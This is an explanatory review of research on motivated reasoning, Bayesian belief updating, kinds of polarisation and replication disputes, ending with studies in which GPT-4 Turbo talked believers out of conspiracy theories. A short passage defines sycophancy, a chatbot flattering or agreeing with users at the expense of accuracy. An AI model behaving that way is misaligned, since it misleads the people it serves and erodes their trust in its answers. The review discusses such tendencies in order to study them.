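# Can AI systems reduce motivated reasoning and polarisation in how people update their beliefs?

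## What are motivated reasoning and polarisation, and what would reducing them mean?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which a person's wish to reach some conclusion, and not only the evidence, affects what they conclude. Psychologists have argued about it since at least the 1950s and have looked for it in how people judge their abilities, their health, other people and politics. Polarisation is the division of a population into camps that disagree strongly about policy, dislike each other, or both. The two overlap when a factual belief, such as whether humans are warming the climate, has become a mark of political membership. People can now consult conversational AI systems about such beliefs. Depending on how a developer sets them up, these systems can argue with a user, help the user check an argument, or simply agree. Judging whether they improve people's beliefs requires probability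 theory, psychology and a decision about what counts as improvement.

### Updating a belief

Belief updating means changing how confident one is in a claim after receiving evidence. The usual standard for doing this well is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory that is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of p therefore corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), and odds of q convert back to a probability of q/(1 + q). The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes, give the rule as one multiplication:

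posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

"Prior" means before the evidence and "posterior" means after it. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that a new speed limit has reduced road deaths in their city. Their prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. They then read a study whose result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives about 1.29, or a probability of about 56%. A neighbour who also starts at 30%, but resents the speed limit, finds fault with the study and treats its result as only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true. The neighbour reaches only about 39%. Both have moved in the right direction, and the neighbour may sincerely feel that they have taken the study into account. But the gap widens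 if a second, independent study of the same strength appears and the neighbour discounts it in the same way. The first person is then at 79% and the neighbour at 49%.

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, points out that Bayes' rule specifies how to use the likelihood ratio but not how to work it out. A motive can affect how someone works it out. But the neighbour's discount is not enough to show motivated reasoning. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a controlled experiment, and in betting and financial markets, that people react too little to strong signals and too much to weak ones. Someone with no feelings about speed limits might have stopped at 39% too. Better evidence of a motive would be that the neighbour discounts studies favourable to the speed limit and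 accepts equally strong unfavourable ones at face value.

### Why a predictable drift is suspicious

Often nobody knows the truth or the correct likelihood ratio, but we can still check belief updates against a property of Bayesian updating called the martingale property. Before you see a piece of evidence, the change you expect in your confidence should average out to zero. The evidence will usually change your confidence, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by how likely each one is, cancel out. If you expected to be more confident tomorrow, you would already have a reason to be more confident today.

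In the speed limit example, the ratio of 3 would arise if the study had a 60% chance of a favourable result when the limit works and a 20% chance when it does not. Someone who is 30% confident that the limit works should then expect a favourable result with probability 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 32%. A favourable result would raise their confidence to 56%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to about 18%. Weighted by 32% and 68%, these two levels average to exactly 30%. If the resentful neighbour halves the ratio for favourable results but counts unfavourable ones at full strength, the levels become 39% and 18%, and their weighted average is between 24% and 25%. An observer who knows how the neighbour treats studies can therefore predict that his confidence will fall on average, before any study exists and without knowing anything about road safety.

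In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the property into a statistical test. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's stated probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For a Bayesian, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average. Someone who keeps changing their mind without becoming surer fails the test, and so does someone who becomes very sure with hardly any movement. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than reduction in uncertainty in forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people. In their model, strong confirmation bias produces the opposite pattern, with too little movement and too much confidence.

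How much a failed test proves is disputed. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst imagines Nathan, a political novice who is 50-50 on whether abortion is wrong and 50-50 on whether guns increase safety. Nathan sees no connection between the two claims, so he thinks there is a 50% chance that they are both true or both false. He also knows that most people who become political end up accepting both claims or rejecting both. If he sees at least a 40% chance of each outcome, and expects to be at least 70% confident in whichever pair of views he adopts, he can predict that his confidence that the claims are both true or both false will rise, on average, to at least 56%. Dorst concludes that standard Bayesian models cannot explain this kind of polarisation. But he denies that Nathan must be irrational, because a person who is reasonably unsure what the rational opinion is can drift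 predictably and still meet other standards of rationality. A reply, *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, rejects that defence. Predictable drift is therefore good evidence that someone is not a standard Bayesian, and a reason to suspect bias, but it does not identify the cause.

### Motives, habits and group loyalties

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews the evidence for motivated reasoning and proposes a mechanism. It responds to critics in the 1970s who argued that every supposed demonstration could be explained without motivation, since people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions were plausible given what they already believed. In Kunda's account, people reason with two kinds of goal. An accuracy goal is to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal is to reach a particular conclusion. Both affect which memories,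 beliefs and rules of inference people apply to a problem. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to support the conclusion they want. For example, a student who wants to believe they will succeed academically recalls successes more readily than failures and builds a theory about why their personality suits study, without noticing that they could also build the opposite theory from what they know.

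Kunda argued that motivated reasoning does not let people believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would persuade "a dispassionate observer", and when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. If Kunda is right, a chatbot could reduce motivated reasoning by offering strong counter-arguments, which make a comfortable justification harder to sustain, or increase it by supplying fluent arguments for whatever the user hopes is true.

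Wanting to be accurate does little for people who have no better method of reasoning, or who think their present one is fine. Kunda cites experiments in which telling people to be unbiased had no effect, but asking them how they would have judged a study if it had found the opposite result removed the bias.

Confirmation bias is a wider term than motivated reasoning. It means favouring evidence that supports what one already believes, whether in searching for evidence or evaluating it, and whatever the cause. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, separates a motivated form, in which people defend a belief they wish to keep, from an unmotivated form, in which they have no stake. In a classic puzzle that shows the unmotivated form, an experimenter tells people that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule. Many guess "successive even numbers" and then test only more sequences of that sort, so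 they never discover that the rule was, say, any increasing numbers. Kunda suggested that motivated reasoning might work through the same habit. The motive would only lead a person to ask "Is my desired conclusion true?", and they would then test that conclusion in the usual one-sided way.

Identity-protective reasoning is motivated reasoning aimed at keeping one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. Kahan argues that it can make sense for the individual, because one citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate but may well affect their standing among friends. In terms of Bayes' rule, someone with confirmation bias derives the likelihood ratio from their prior belief, while someone protecting an identity derives it from what their group would like to be true. The two are easy to confuse because group loyalty usually shaped the prior belief as well.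 To tell them apart, a researcher can change what the evidence means for the group without changing the prior belief. Kahan describes one such experiment, in which people with pro-market views rated evidence of global warming as stronger after reading about geoengineering, a technological remedy that would not require limits on commerce.

Kahan also shows that the gap between parties can widen without any bias. In his example, three Democrats and three Republicans read a study supporting human-caused climate change, and all six think it deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. The Democrats start at 33%, 67% and 91% and rise to 60%, 86% and 97%. One Republican rises from 1% to 3%. The other two, at 9% and 67%, had already taken the study into account, so they are right not to change their estimates. The average gap between the parties grows from 38 to about 55 percentage points, although everyone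 has followed the rule. For the same reason, a gap that narrows after people talk to a chatbot does not show that they are reasoning with less bias.

### Three meanings of polarisation

Issue polarisation is how far apart or how extreme people's positions on a policy question are. Affective polarisation is the gap between warmth towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other. Researchers often measure it by asking respondents to rate how warm or cold they feel towards each party on a "feelings thermometer" and taking the difference between the scores (Álvarez-González and Roige, 2026). *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of nearly 15 years of work, warns of significant uncertainty about how best to measure it. Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the two sides are, accurately or not.

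Suppose two voters, Anna and Ben, disagree about a carbon tax. On a scale from 0 to 100, Anna's support is 80 and Ben's is 20, a gap of 60. Each thinks the other is more extreme than they are. Anna puts Ben at 0 and Ben puts Anna at 100, so both perceive a gap of 80. Each also rates their warmth towards their own side at 75 and towards the other side at 15, an affective gap of 60. They talk for an hour and neither changes position, so issue polarisation stays the same. But each now knows where the other stands, so the perceived gap falls to the true 60. Each also warms to the other side by 15 points, which reduces the affective gap to 45.

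*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) similarly found, in a field experiment on Facebook, that exposure to news from the other side's outlets reduced hostility towards the opposing party, with no evidence of an effect on political opinions. A claim that an intervention "reduces polarisation" can therefore be true of hostility between parties but false of differences in political opinion.

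### Language models and their own drift

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and a chatbot is one set up for conversation. Developers and researchers steer a chatbot with a system prompt, hidden instructions that set its task and manner before the user writes anything. With different system prompts, the same model can rebut a user's belief, mediate a dispute or promote a policy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Political slant is a systematic lean in a model's answers towards one political side.

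A chatbot's expressed confidence can also drift as it reasons. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) had a second model rate how confident a language model sounded at the start and end of its reasoning, then measured how well the starting rating predicted the change. The martingale property requires the slope between starting rating and change to be zero. A positive slope means that the model tends to become more confident in its initial view. The study found this entrenchment across forecasting questions, value-laden questions and reviews of academic papers, in models of the GPT-4o and Llama 4 generation, and under system prompts that told the model either to hold to its first view or to challenge it. On questions whose answers later became known, more entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses the same property to define when a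 model's sequence of answers settles into a stable belief. "Belief" here means only the confidence that a model expresses in its output.

### What would count as success

Whether someone has changed their mind is easy to measure, but people can change their minds for the worse. The first way to judge a change is by accuracy, meaning whether beliefs end up closer to the truth. For claims with a known answer, researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a single claim, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better.

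The second is extremity, or how far a position lies from the middle of the scale. Moving towards the middle can make a belief less accurate, because the truth may lie at one end. If a chatbot's balanced presentation lowers someone's confidence that smoking causes lung cancer from 95% to 60%, that person becomes more moderate, but their Brier score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.16. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) found that having people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election reduced both political polarisation and factual news knowledge. On questions of value, such as how heavily to tax inheritance, there may be no agreed truth against which to judge whether a move to the centre is more accurate.

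The third criterion is dependence on identity, meaning how much the weight a person gives to evidence changes with whose side it helps. Researchers can measure it by holding the evidence fixed and varying its political meaning. A chatbot might correct a person's beliefs about vaccines by supplying good facts without changing this dependence, in which case the person will reason no better about the next politically charged topic.

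Coherence, the fourth, means that a set of beliefs or probabilities is consistent. Someone who gives a 70% chance that a carbon tax will cut emissions and a 50% chance that it will not has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%. Anyone can spot this without knowing the effects of carbon taxes, which makes coherence convenient to test. But fixing incoherence does not guarantee accuracy, because consistent beliefs can still be false.

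The last measure is durability, which applies to all the others. A person who reports a new opinion at the end of a conversation may have revised a belief, or may be repeating an argument they will forget by the following week. Researchers can tell which only by asking again later.

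## How strongly do motives bend what people believe?

Much of the research on this question starts from a Stanford experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 undergraduates who had answered a survey. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. For each study, the student first saw only the result, and then a fuller account with criticisms of the method.

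The students rated a study's quality higher when its conclusion matched their own view. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the favourable study at 1.5 and the unfavourable one at −1.6. Opponents rated both negatively, with the favourable study at −2.1 and the unfavourable one at −0.3. At the end, supporters said they had become more supportive, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had become more opposed, by 1.7, so the mixed evidence seemed to have driven the two groups further apart.

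When students had seen only the result cards, supporters and opponents both said their views had moved towards whatever each card reported. After reading the details and criticisms, supporters reported becoming more supportive whichever study they had just read, and opponents reported becoming more opposed. This fits Kunda's view that people need materials from which to build a justification.

But the students only reported how much they thought they had changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four further studies and again found polarisation on the death penalty when people reported their own change. Researchers who compared people's stated attitudes before and after mostly failed to find it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real shifts from a moderate to a more extreme position are infrequent after mixed evidence. The Stanford experiment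 also had no control group, so nobody knows what the students would have said after only thinking about executions for an hour.

### Sceptical readers and skilled readers

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that earlier experiments had failed to find polarisation because their arguments were too bland to provoke a reaction. They instead used arguments from real campaigners, including the National Rifle Association, and measured attitudes with six questions before and after. The participants were 126 students in one experiment and 136 in another, and the topics were affirmative action and gun control. The students were told to be even-handed and that they would have to explain the controversy to other students, which should have encouraged them to aim for accuracy.

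The students in Taber and Lodge's study were not even-handed. In one task, they could open eight of sixteen hidden arguments, each labelled with the group that had made it. The third of students who knew most about politics chose arguments from their own side 70–75% of the time. In another task, everyone rated the same eight arguments about a policy, four for and four against. Students with strong attitudes and those who knew a lot about politics rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. They also spent 25–50% longer on the arguments they disliked. When the researchers asked one group to write down their thoughts, they wrote more about those arguments, and almost all the extra thoughts were objections.

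To test for polarisation, Taber and Lodge plotted each student's later attitude against the earlier one. A slope of 1 means no overall change, and a slope above 1 means that people on each side became more extreme. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. Students with weak attitudes did not polarise. This is better evidence than the Stanford students' impressions of themselves, but the experiment also lacked a group that read nothing. Taber and Lodge also could not assign political knowledge, only measure it, so the knowledgeable students may have differed from the rest in many other ways.

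If knowledge helps people defend what they already believe, skill with numbers might too. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) with a problem that people tend to get wrong unless they compare proportions. Suppose 200 of 300 patients who used a skin cream improved, compared with 80 of 100 who didn't. Someone who looks only at the 200 recoveries may conclude that the cream works, although the improvement rate was lower with it (67%) than without it (80%). People who were good with numbers did much better than the rest when the data described a treatment for a rash. When the same data described a ban on guns, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, most widely among the people who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues argued that these people save their effort for results that threaten their group's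 position.

The finding became famous, and then other researchers had trouble repeating it. Ballarini and Sloman said they had failed to replicate it, but a 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters then reported results similar to the original in a large online sample. But Persson and colleagues did not find the effect in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), for which they had fixed their analysis in advance. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tried to meet the objections to earlier replications and used a large probability sample of Americans. They did not find the effect either. A philosophical article, *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, lists three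 more studies that did not find it and calls the science "hardly settled".

On balance, the evidence now goes against the claim that skill with numbers makes political bias worse. But people could still be biased to much the same degree whatever their skill.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

A more alarming idea was that correcting a false belief strengthens it. In experiments in 2005 and 2006, Nyhan and Reifler added corrections to mock news articles on topics such as weapons of mass destruction in Iraq and funding for stem cell research. The corrections often failed to change the beliefs of ideological groups that found them unwelcome, and in some cases made those groups hold the false belief more firmly. Nyhan and Reifler published the results in 2010, and this "backfire effect" became a standard reason to doubt that facts can settle political arguments.

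According to Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Wood and Porter later ran 36 versions of the experiment on a range of issues, found a backfire in only one, and failed to reproduce the original results. A related effect has held up better. In two studies by Nyhan, Reifler and others, correcting a myth about vaccines made people who were already wary of vaccination say they were less likely to get vaccinated. But this result concerns intentions, and a person can accept a correction about one danger of a vaccine and still dislike the vaccine.

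Guess and Coppock also ran three experiments, with the control or comparison groups that the Stanford experiment lacked. They defined a backlash as people's views moving against the evidence they saw, relative to the views of people who did not see it. They looked for a backlash separately among supporters and opponents of each policy.

The first experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans shortly after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando, when one might expect people to be most defensive about guns. Among supporters of gun control, evidence that it does not work reduced the share who wanted stricter laws from 93% to about 85%. Views on specific gun policies barely changed among either supporters or opponents. In the second experiment, about 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Compared with seeing one video from each side, seeing two videos against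 a higher minimum wage lowered the hourly wage its supporters favoured by about $1.70. Seeing two videos in favour raised the wage opponents favoured by about 60 cents, though that estimate is less certain.

The third experiment reused the Stanford materials, with about 680 people. Some read two studies that favoured the death penalty, some read two against it, and others read mixed or inconclusive pairs. When people who had read the mixed pair reported how their own views had changed, the results matched the Stanford pattern almost exactly, including the biased ratings. But in the comparison between randomly assigned groups, reading two favourable studies instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, and by nearly the same amount for supporters and opponents. Support for the death penalty moved less, by about 0.7 points among supporters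 and 0.2 among opponents.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects ran in the direction of the evidence, and 11 of them were statistically significant. An *Errata On Guess and Coppock* later corrected eight errors in the published article, including some participant counts, without changing this conclusion. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide a few people who moved against the evidence, so they conclude that backlash is rare, not that it never happens. Coppock (2016) had reached a similar view from 20 survey experiments and summed it up in the title of his dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*. People on opposite sides of an issue tend to move a little in the same direction, so they stay about as far apart as before.

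One objection is that the participants may not have cared enough about these issues. *Confronting Core Issues* addressed this by asking people which political position they cared about most and having the language model GPT-3 write arguments against it. People became more extreme only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Tone may therefore explain some of the times people remember their own arguments backfiring.

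### The same pattern without a motive

People rate unwelcome studies as poor, yet they still shift their beliefs towards the findings, so perhaps the biased ratings were never good evidence of a motive. Several researchers have argued that most of the classic findings could come from people with no directional goal.

Suppose two people each give a 50% chance to the claim that a new policing scheme has reduced burglaries, and both read a report that it has. The first thinks the source is right 80% of the time on questions like this. For that reader, the report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.8/0.2), so confidence rises to 80%. The second thinks the source is right only 40% of the time, which makes the ratio about 0.67 (0.4/0.6), so confidence falls to 40%. They end up 40 points apart, although neither wanted the claim to be true or false. An experimenter who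 knew only their confidence before and after reading the report might call the second reader's response a backfire.

Unequal trust can come from honest reasoning. For example, a woman might be 90% sure that the scheme works. She has never heard of the source, and thinks it equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). If it reports that the scheme failed, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence that the source is good from 50% to about 26%, because she would expect a good source to report success. If it reports success, her confidence in the source rises to about 62%. She thinks better of the source when it agrees with her, just as the Stanford students did. But the unfavourable report still reduces her confidence in the scheme, from 90% to about 79%. A sceptic who starts at 10% would fall to about 5% after the same report, and would trust the source more.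 Both move in the same direction while disagreeing about how good the evidence is, which is what Guess and Coppock observed.

What people believe and what they want to believe usually go together, so an experimenter who sees people resist unwelcome evidence cannot tell whether their existing beliefs or their desires are responsible. Druckman and McGrath called this an observational equivalence problem, and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued that the standard experimental designs suffer from it. The geoengineering experiment that Kahan describes was an attempt to avoid this problem by giving the evidence a new political meaning, but a new political meaning can also change whom it is reasonable to trust. Its pro-market participants may have concluded that the people behind the evidence of global warming were not just looking for an excuse to regulate business.

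Comparing people with an ideal Bayesian is no simpler. Little argued that researchers have trouble both establishing such a benchmark and interpreting departures from it. Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Breaking Through the Information Bubble*. In a textbook experiment with coloured balls in urns, the experimenter knows the correct likelihood ratio, but nobody knows the correct ratio for a pundit's prediction in a newspaper. Bronnikov and colleagues can only infer the ratio a person used from that person's odds before and after seeing the evidence. Moving from 50% to 60% implies a ratio of 1.5, while moving from 80% to 90% implies a ratio of 2.25, although both are ten-point changes. The calculation shows how much weight a person put on the evidence, but not why.

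This critique shows that the results can be explained without a motive, but not that no motive was present. It also leaves open how people came by their priors and their distrust. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the field's open questions, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out that judging new evidence by old beliefs is sensible only if one acquired the old beliefs sensibly. Someone who distrusts a newspaper because it has often been wrong has a better reason to doubt its next report than someone who distrusts it because their friends do.

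The review also separates the question of how people reason from the question of how they should. On one view of rationality, people may reasonably be harder on evidence that contradicts what they have good reason to believe. On another, they should judge a study's quality without regard to its result. The Stanford students broke the second standard but perhaps not the first, and no experiment can decide which standard is right. Hutmacher and colleagues have no doubt that motivated reasoning exists, and they note that its critics do not usually deny it. They consider it unsettled when motivated reasoning occurs, by what process, and how to recognise it.

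### Experiments designed to isolate the motive

One approach is to measure beliefs and wishes separately. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a study by Celniker and Ditto, who asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it. The participants, only some of whom knew the results, then judged the methods of an invented study of the policy. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgments. The separation is imperfect, since liking a policy may lead people to believe it works, or the reverse.

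Michael Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* goes further, using a design that removes the influence of prior beliefs. Participants estimate a politically charged fact by choosing a number they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. They then receive a message saying that the true answer is higher, or that it is lower, than their estimate. The message comes either from a source that always tells the truth or from one that always says the opposite, and participants judge how likely it is that the source is the truthful one. Since participants consider "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true, they should expect either message equally often from both sources. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change anyone's opinion of the source. But participants put more trust in messages that favoured their party.

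That result is hard to explain without a motive, because the estimates already include whatever participants believed about the topic. The main alternative explanation is that the estimates were careless. Someone who typed in a hasty number could honestly find a message on one side of it more plausible. Even so, this is some of the clearest evidence that political wishes affect people's judgments, and it concerns whom to trust, the judgment that the Bayesian critics emphasise.

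Another approach is to pay people to be accurate. If partisans discount the other side's advice because taking it is unpleasant, a large enough payment should make them take more of it. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, tested this with 3,206 American partisans, who rated the accuracy of non-political news headlines. After giving a first rating, each participant saw a Democrat's or a Republican's rating and could revise their own. The advice always matched the average rating of professional fact-checkers, so the best response was to copy it. An accurate final rating earned some participants up to $10 and others one cent.

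Democrats took less advice from Republicans than from Democrats, while Republicans showed no such bias. The higher payment did not narrow the gap, as Zhang and Rand had expected it to. Democrats also said that Democrats were better at the task, which was untrue in this sample. They said so just as often when a correct answer was worth $10. Zhang and Rand conclude that the bias came from a sincere mistake. When participants learned that the other party's members had done better in 17 of 20 comparisons, they shifted their estimates towards the other party by about 19 percentage points.

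The failure of the payments is weaker evidence against motives than it looks. Money can change people's answers only if they have better ones to give. In Kunda's account, people do not notice their own bias, so a Democrat who had come to think poorly of Republicans because it was comfortable to do so would still report that opinion sincerely, however much they were paid. Zhang and Rand accept that motives may have helped to form the opinion. They also note that $10 may have been too little and that they tested only one non-political task. Hutmacher and colleagues cite other experiments in which incentives for accuracy did reduce motivated reasoning to some degree.

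Experiments with many rounds can show whether distrust lasts as people gain experience. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023), in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, had Democrats and Republicans revise estimates after hearing from a member of their own party or the other one, and let them learn over time which sources were reliable. Participants at first trusted their own side more, especially those most hostile to the other party. With experience, this bias shrank or even reversed, as they came to rely on whichever source was accurate. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025), the later journal article, reports three experiments with the same pattern. Learning was no slower for political content, and paying participants for accuracy made no difference. Uncertainty about how reliable the sources were did hinder learning.

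A strong motive to protect one's group should have slowed that learning, so these results favour the view that distrust is largely a mistaken first impression. But participants received outside feedback on who had been right. People who argue about immigration or taxes rarely get such feedback, and motives can influence beliefs more when feedback is ambiguous.

Four days before the 2024 US presidential election, Bronnikov and colleagues showed people an expert's forecast that Donald Trump would win, or one that he would lose, as quoted by either *The New York Times* or Fox News. The largest changes came from Republicans who read in the *Times* that Trump would win, and from Democrats who read on Fox that he would lose. Bronnikov and colleagues attribute this to surprise, since readers did not expect these reports from these outlets. A Bayesian would also give extra weight to a report that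 goes against its source's usual leaning. But both groups were also reading good news for their own side, so wishful thinking could have contributed.

### Belief as a bet

If motives do matter, it would help to know exactly where they enter. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, offers a mathematical model in which they enter after the evidence has been weighed. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain or lose. In the model, a person unconsciously works out the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule, and then adopts the belief with the highest expected value:

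V(A) = Σ V(A, H) × P(H | O)

Here A is the hypothesis the person might accept, H is the true hypothesis, and O is what the person has observed. V(A, H) is the value of accepting A when H is true, which can include money, comfort and the approval of friends. The sum runs over all hypotheses that might be true.

A hypothetical oil executive is deciding whether climate change is real or a hoax. Accepting climate change is worth 2 to him whether or not it is real, while believing it is a hoax is worth 8 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. If he unconsciously puts the probability of climate change at p, believing in the hoax has an expected value of 8 × (1 − p), which exceeds 2 whenever p is below 75%. At 70%, he sincerely believes in the hoax, even though he has unconsciously concluded that climate change is probably real. More evidence could change his mind by raising p above 75%. Different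 stakes could also change his mind. If being right about a hoax were worth only 4 to him, he would accept climate change once p passed 50%.

The model makes motivated reasoning precise and explains how a person can respond to evidence and still hold a belief that suits them. It still has the identification problem, because a researcher who can choose the values freely can fit almost any belief. Rigoli presents the model as a theoretical contribution and leaves open how much motives matter in practice. He also cites its ability to accommodate the backfire effect as a strength, but this is a weaker point in its favour now that the effect has proved so rare.

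*Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) reviews evidence that people sometimes approve of their bias, whereas Kunda and Rigoli both assume that people are unaware of it. In one study, participants read about a newly married man whose evidence suggested a 70% chance of divorce. They judged him more justified in believing that the chance was zero. They also thought people should give friends the benefit of the doubt beyond what the evidence supports. If some partisans regard loyalty as a good reason for a belief, teaching them to weigh evidence better will not be enough, because they do not accept that evidence alone should decide what they believe.

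### What each account predicts for AI

If the problem is mainly priors and distrust, an AI system that supplies accurate, relevant evidence should help, as long as people consider it reliable. Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance and thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time should rise to about 31% when the chatbot supports the claim. With the same starting point, someone who thinks it is right only 40% of the time should drop to about 7%. More arguments from the same chatbot would do little for the second person, who doubts the chatbot itself. A record of checkable answers might do more, since participants in the source-learning experiments overcame their distrust when they could see who had been right.

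If motives are the main problem, the same evidence should have less effect. Rigoli's executive might hear several good arguments and still believe in the hoax, because they have not yet outweighed the benefit he gets from the belief. An AI system would then have to present overwhelming evidence or make the conclusion less unwelcome. Hutmacher and colleagues give an example of the second approach. A conservative may accept climate policy more readily when it is presented as a way to protect God's creation than as a criticism of capitalism.

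The accounts also imply different effects when an AI system gives people more reasoning power. If people mainly use their reasoning skill to defend their side, as Kahan and colleagues proposed, a tool that finds flaws in any study on request would widen political disagreements. The failed replications make that less likely as a general rule, but Taber and Lodge's students put their extra effort into objections to the other side, and a chatbot can produce such objections in seconds.

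Under both accounts, a conversation with a chatbot could bring someone closer to the truth, so that result alone would not show which account is right. A better test would give people equally strong evidence for welcome and unwelcome conclusions, from a chatbot they trust equally in both cases, and account for their prior beliefs. If the unwelcome evidence still moved them less, a motive would explain the difference better than distrust or prior beliefs would.

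## Can a chatbot change beliefs that people hold as part of their identity?

Conspiracy theories explain important events as the secret work of powerful, malevolent people. Many psychologists think people believe these theories to satisfy needs, such as the need for certainty, for control or to feel unusual, and defend them to protect an identity. If that is right, a chatbot that supplies facts should do very little to change believers' minds.

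In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand proposed a simpler explanation for past failures. Perhaps nobody had given believers good enough evidence. Committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and two believers in the same theory may have quite different reasons, so a rebuttal written for everyone misses most of those reasons. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a later study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, shows how much the reasons vary. When 112 people explained why they believed in the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians, 60% of their claims each appeared in only one person's explanation.

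### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Each participant in the 2024 experiments described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, summarised the theory in one sentence. The participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who gave it less than 50. They randomly assigned about 60% of the remaining participants to discuss their theory with the model, and the others, the control group, to discuss an unrelated subject with it, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

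In the treatment group, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give the theory up. If someone thought the Moon landings were faked because the flag seems to wave, the model could explain that a horizontal rod held the flag out, whereas a general article might only list NASA's achievements. Participants knew they were talking to an AI system. They replied over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, then rated the same sentence again.

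Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Across the two studies, which had 2,190 participants in total, the treatment reduced belief by about 20% of its starting level. Costello and colleagues contacted people from the first study again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. If everyone who did not respond had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

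Participants in the first study had also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories. The treatment group's average belief in the ones they had not discussed fell by about 3 points, and two months later it was still about 2.5 points below its starting level. For theories that a participant had initially believed, belief immediately fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. In the second study, people who had discussed their theory also said they were more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted it. Their intention to join protests supporting it, which was low to begin with, did not change significantly.

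The new beliefs were probably more accurate than the old ones. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief in it did not fall, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

Costello and colleagues reported effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, whereas one meta-analysis of earlier interventions had found an average of 0.16. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that the effects were four to five times larger than Costello's team had expected, and that the team rechecked all the data. Part of the contrast comes from measuring effects in standard deviations. The researchers had excluded everyone who started below 50, which made the starting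 ratings vary less, so a given fall in points equals more standard deviations. The falls in points are a better guide to how much people changed.

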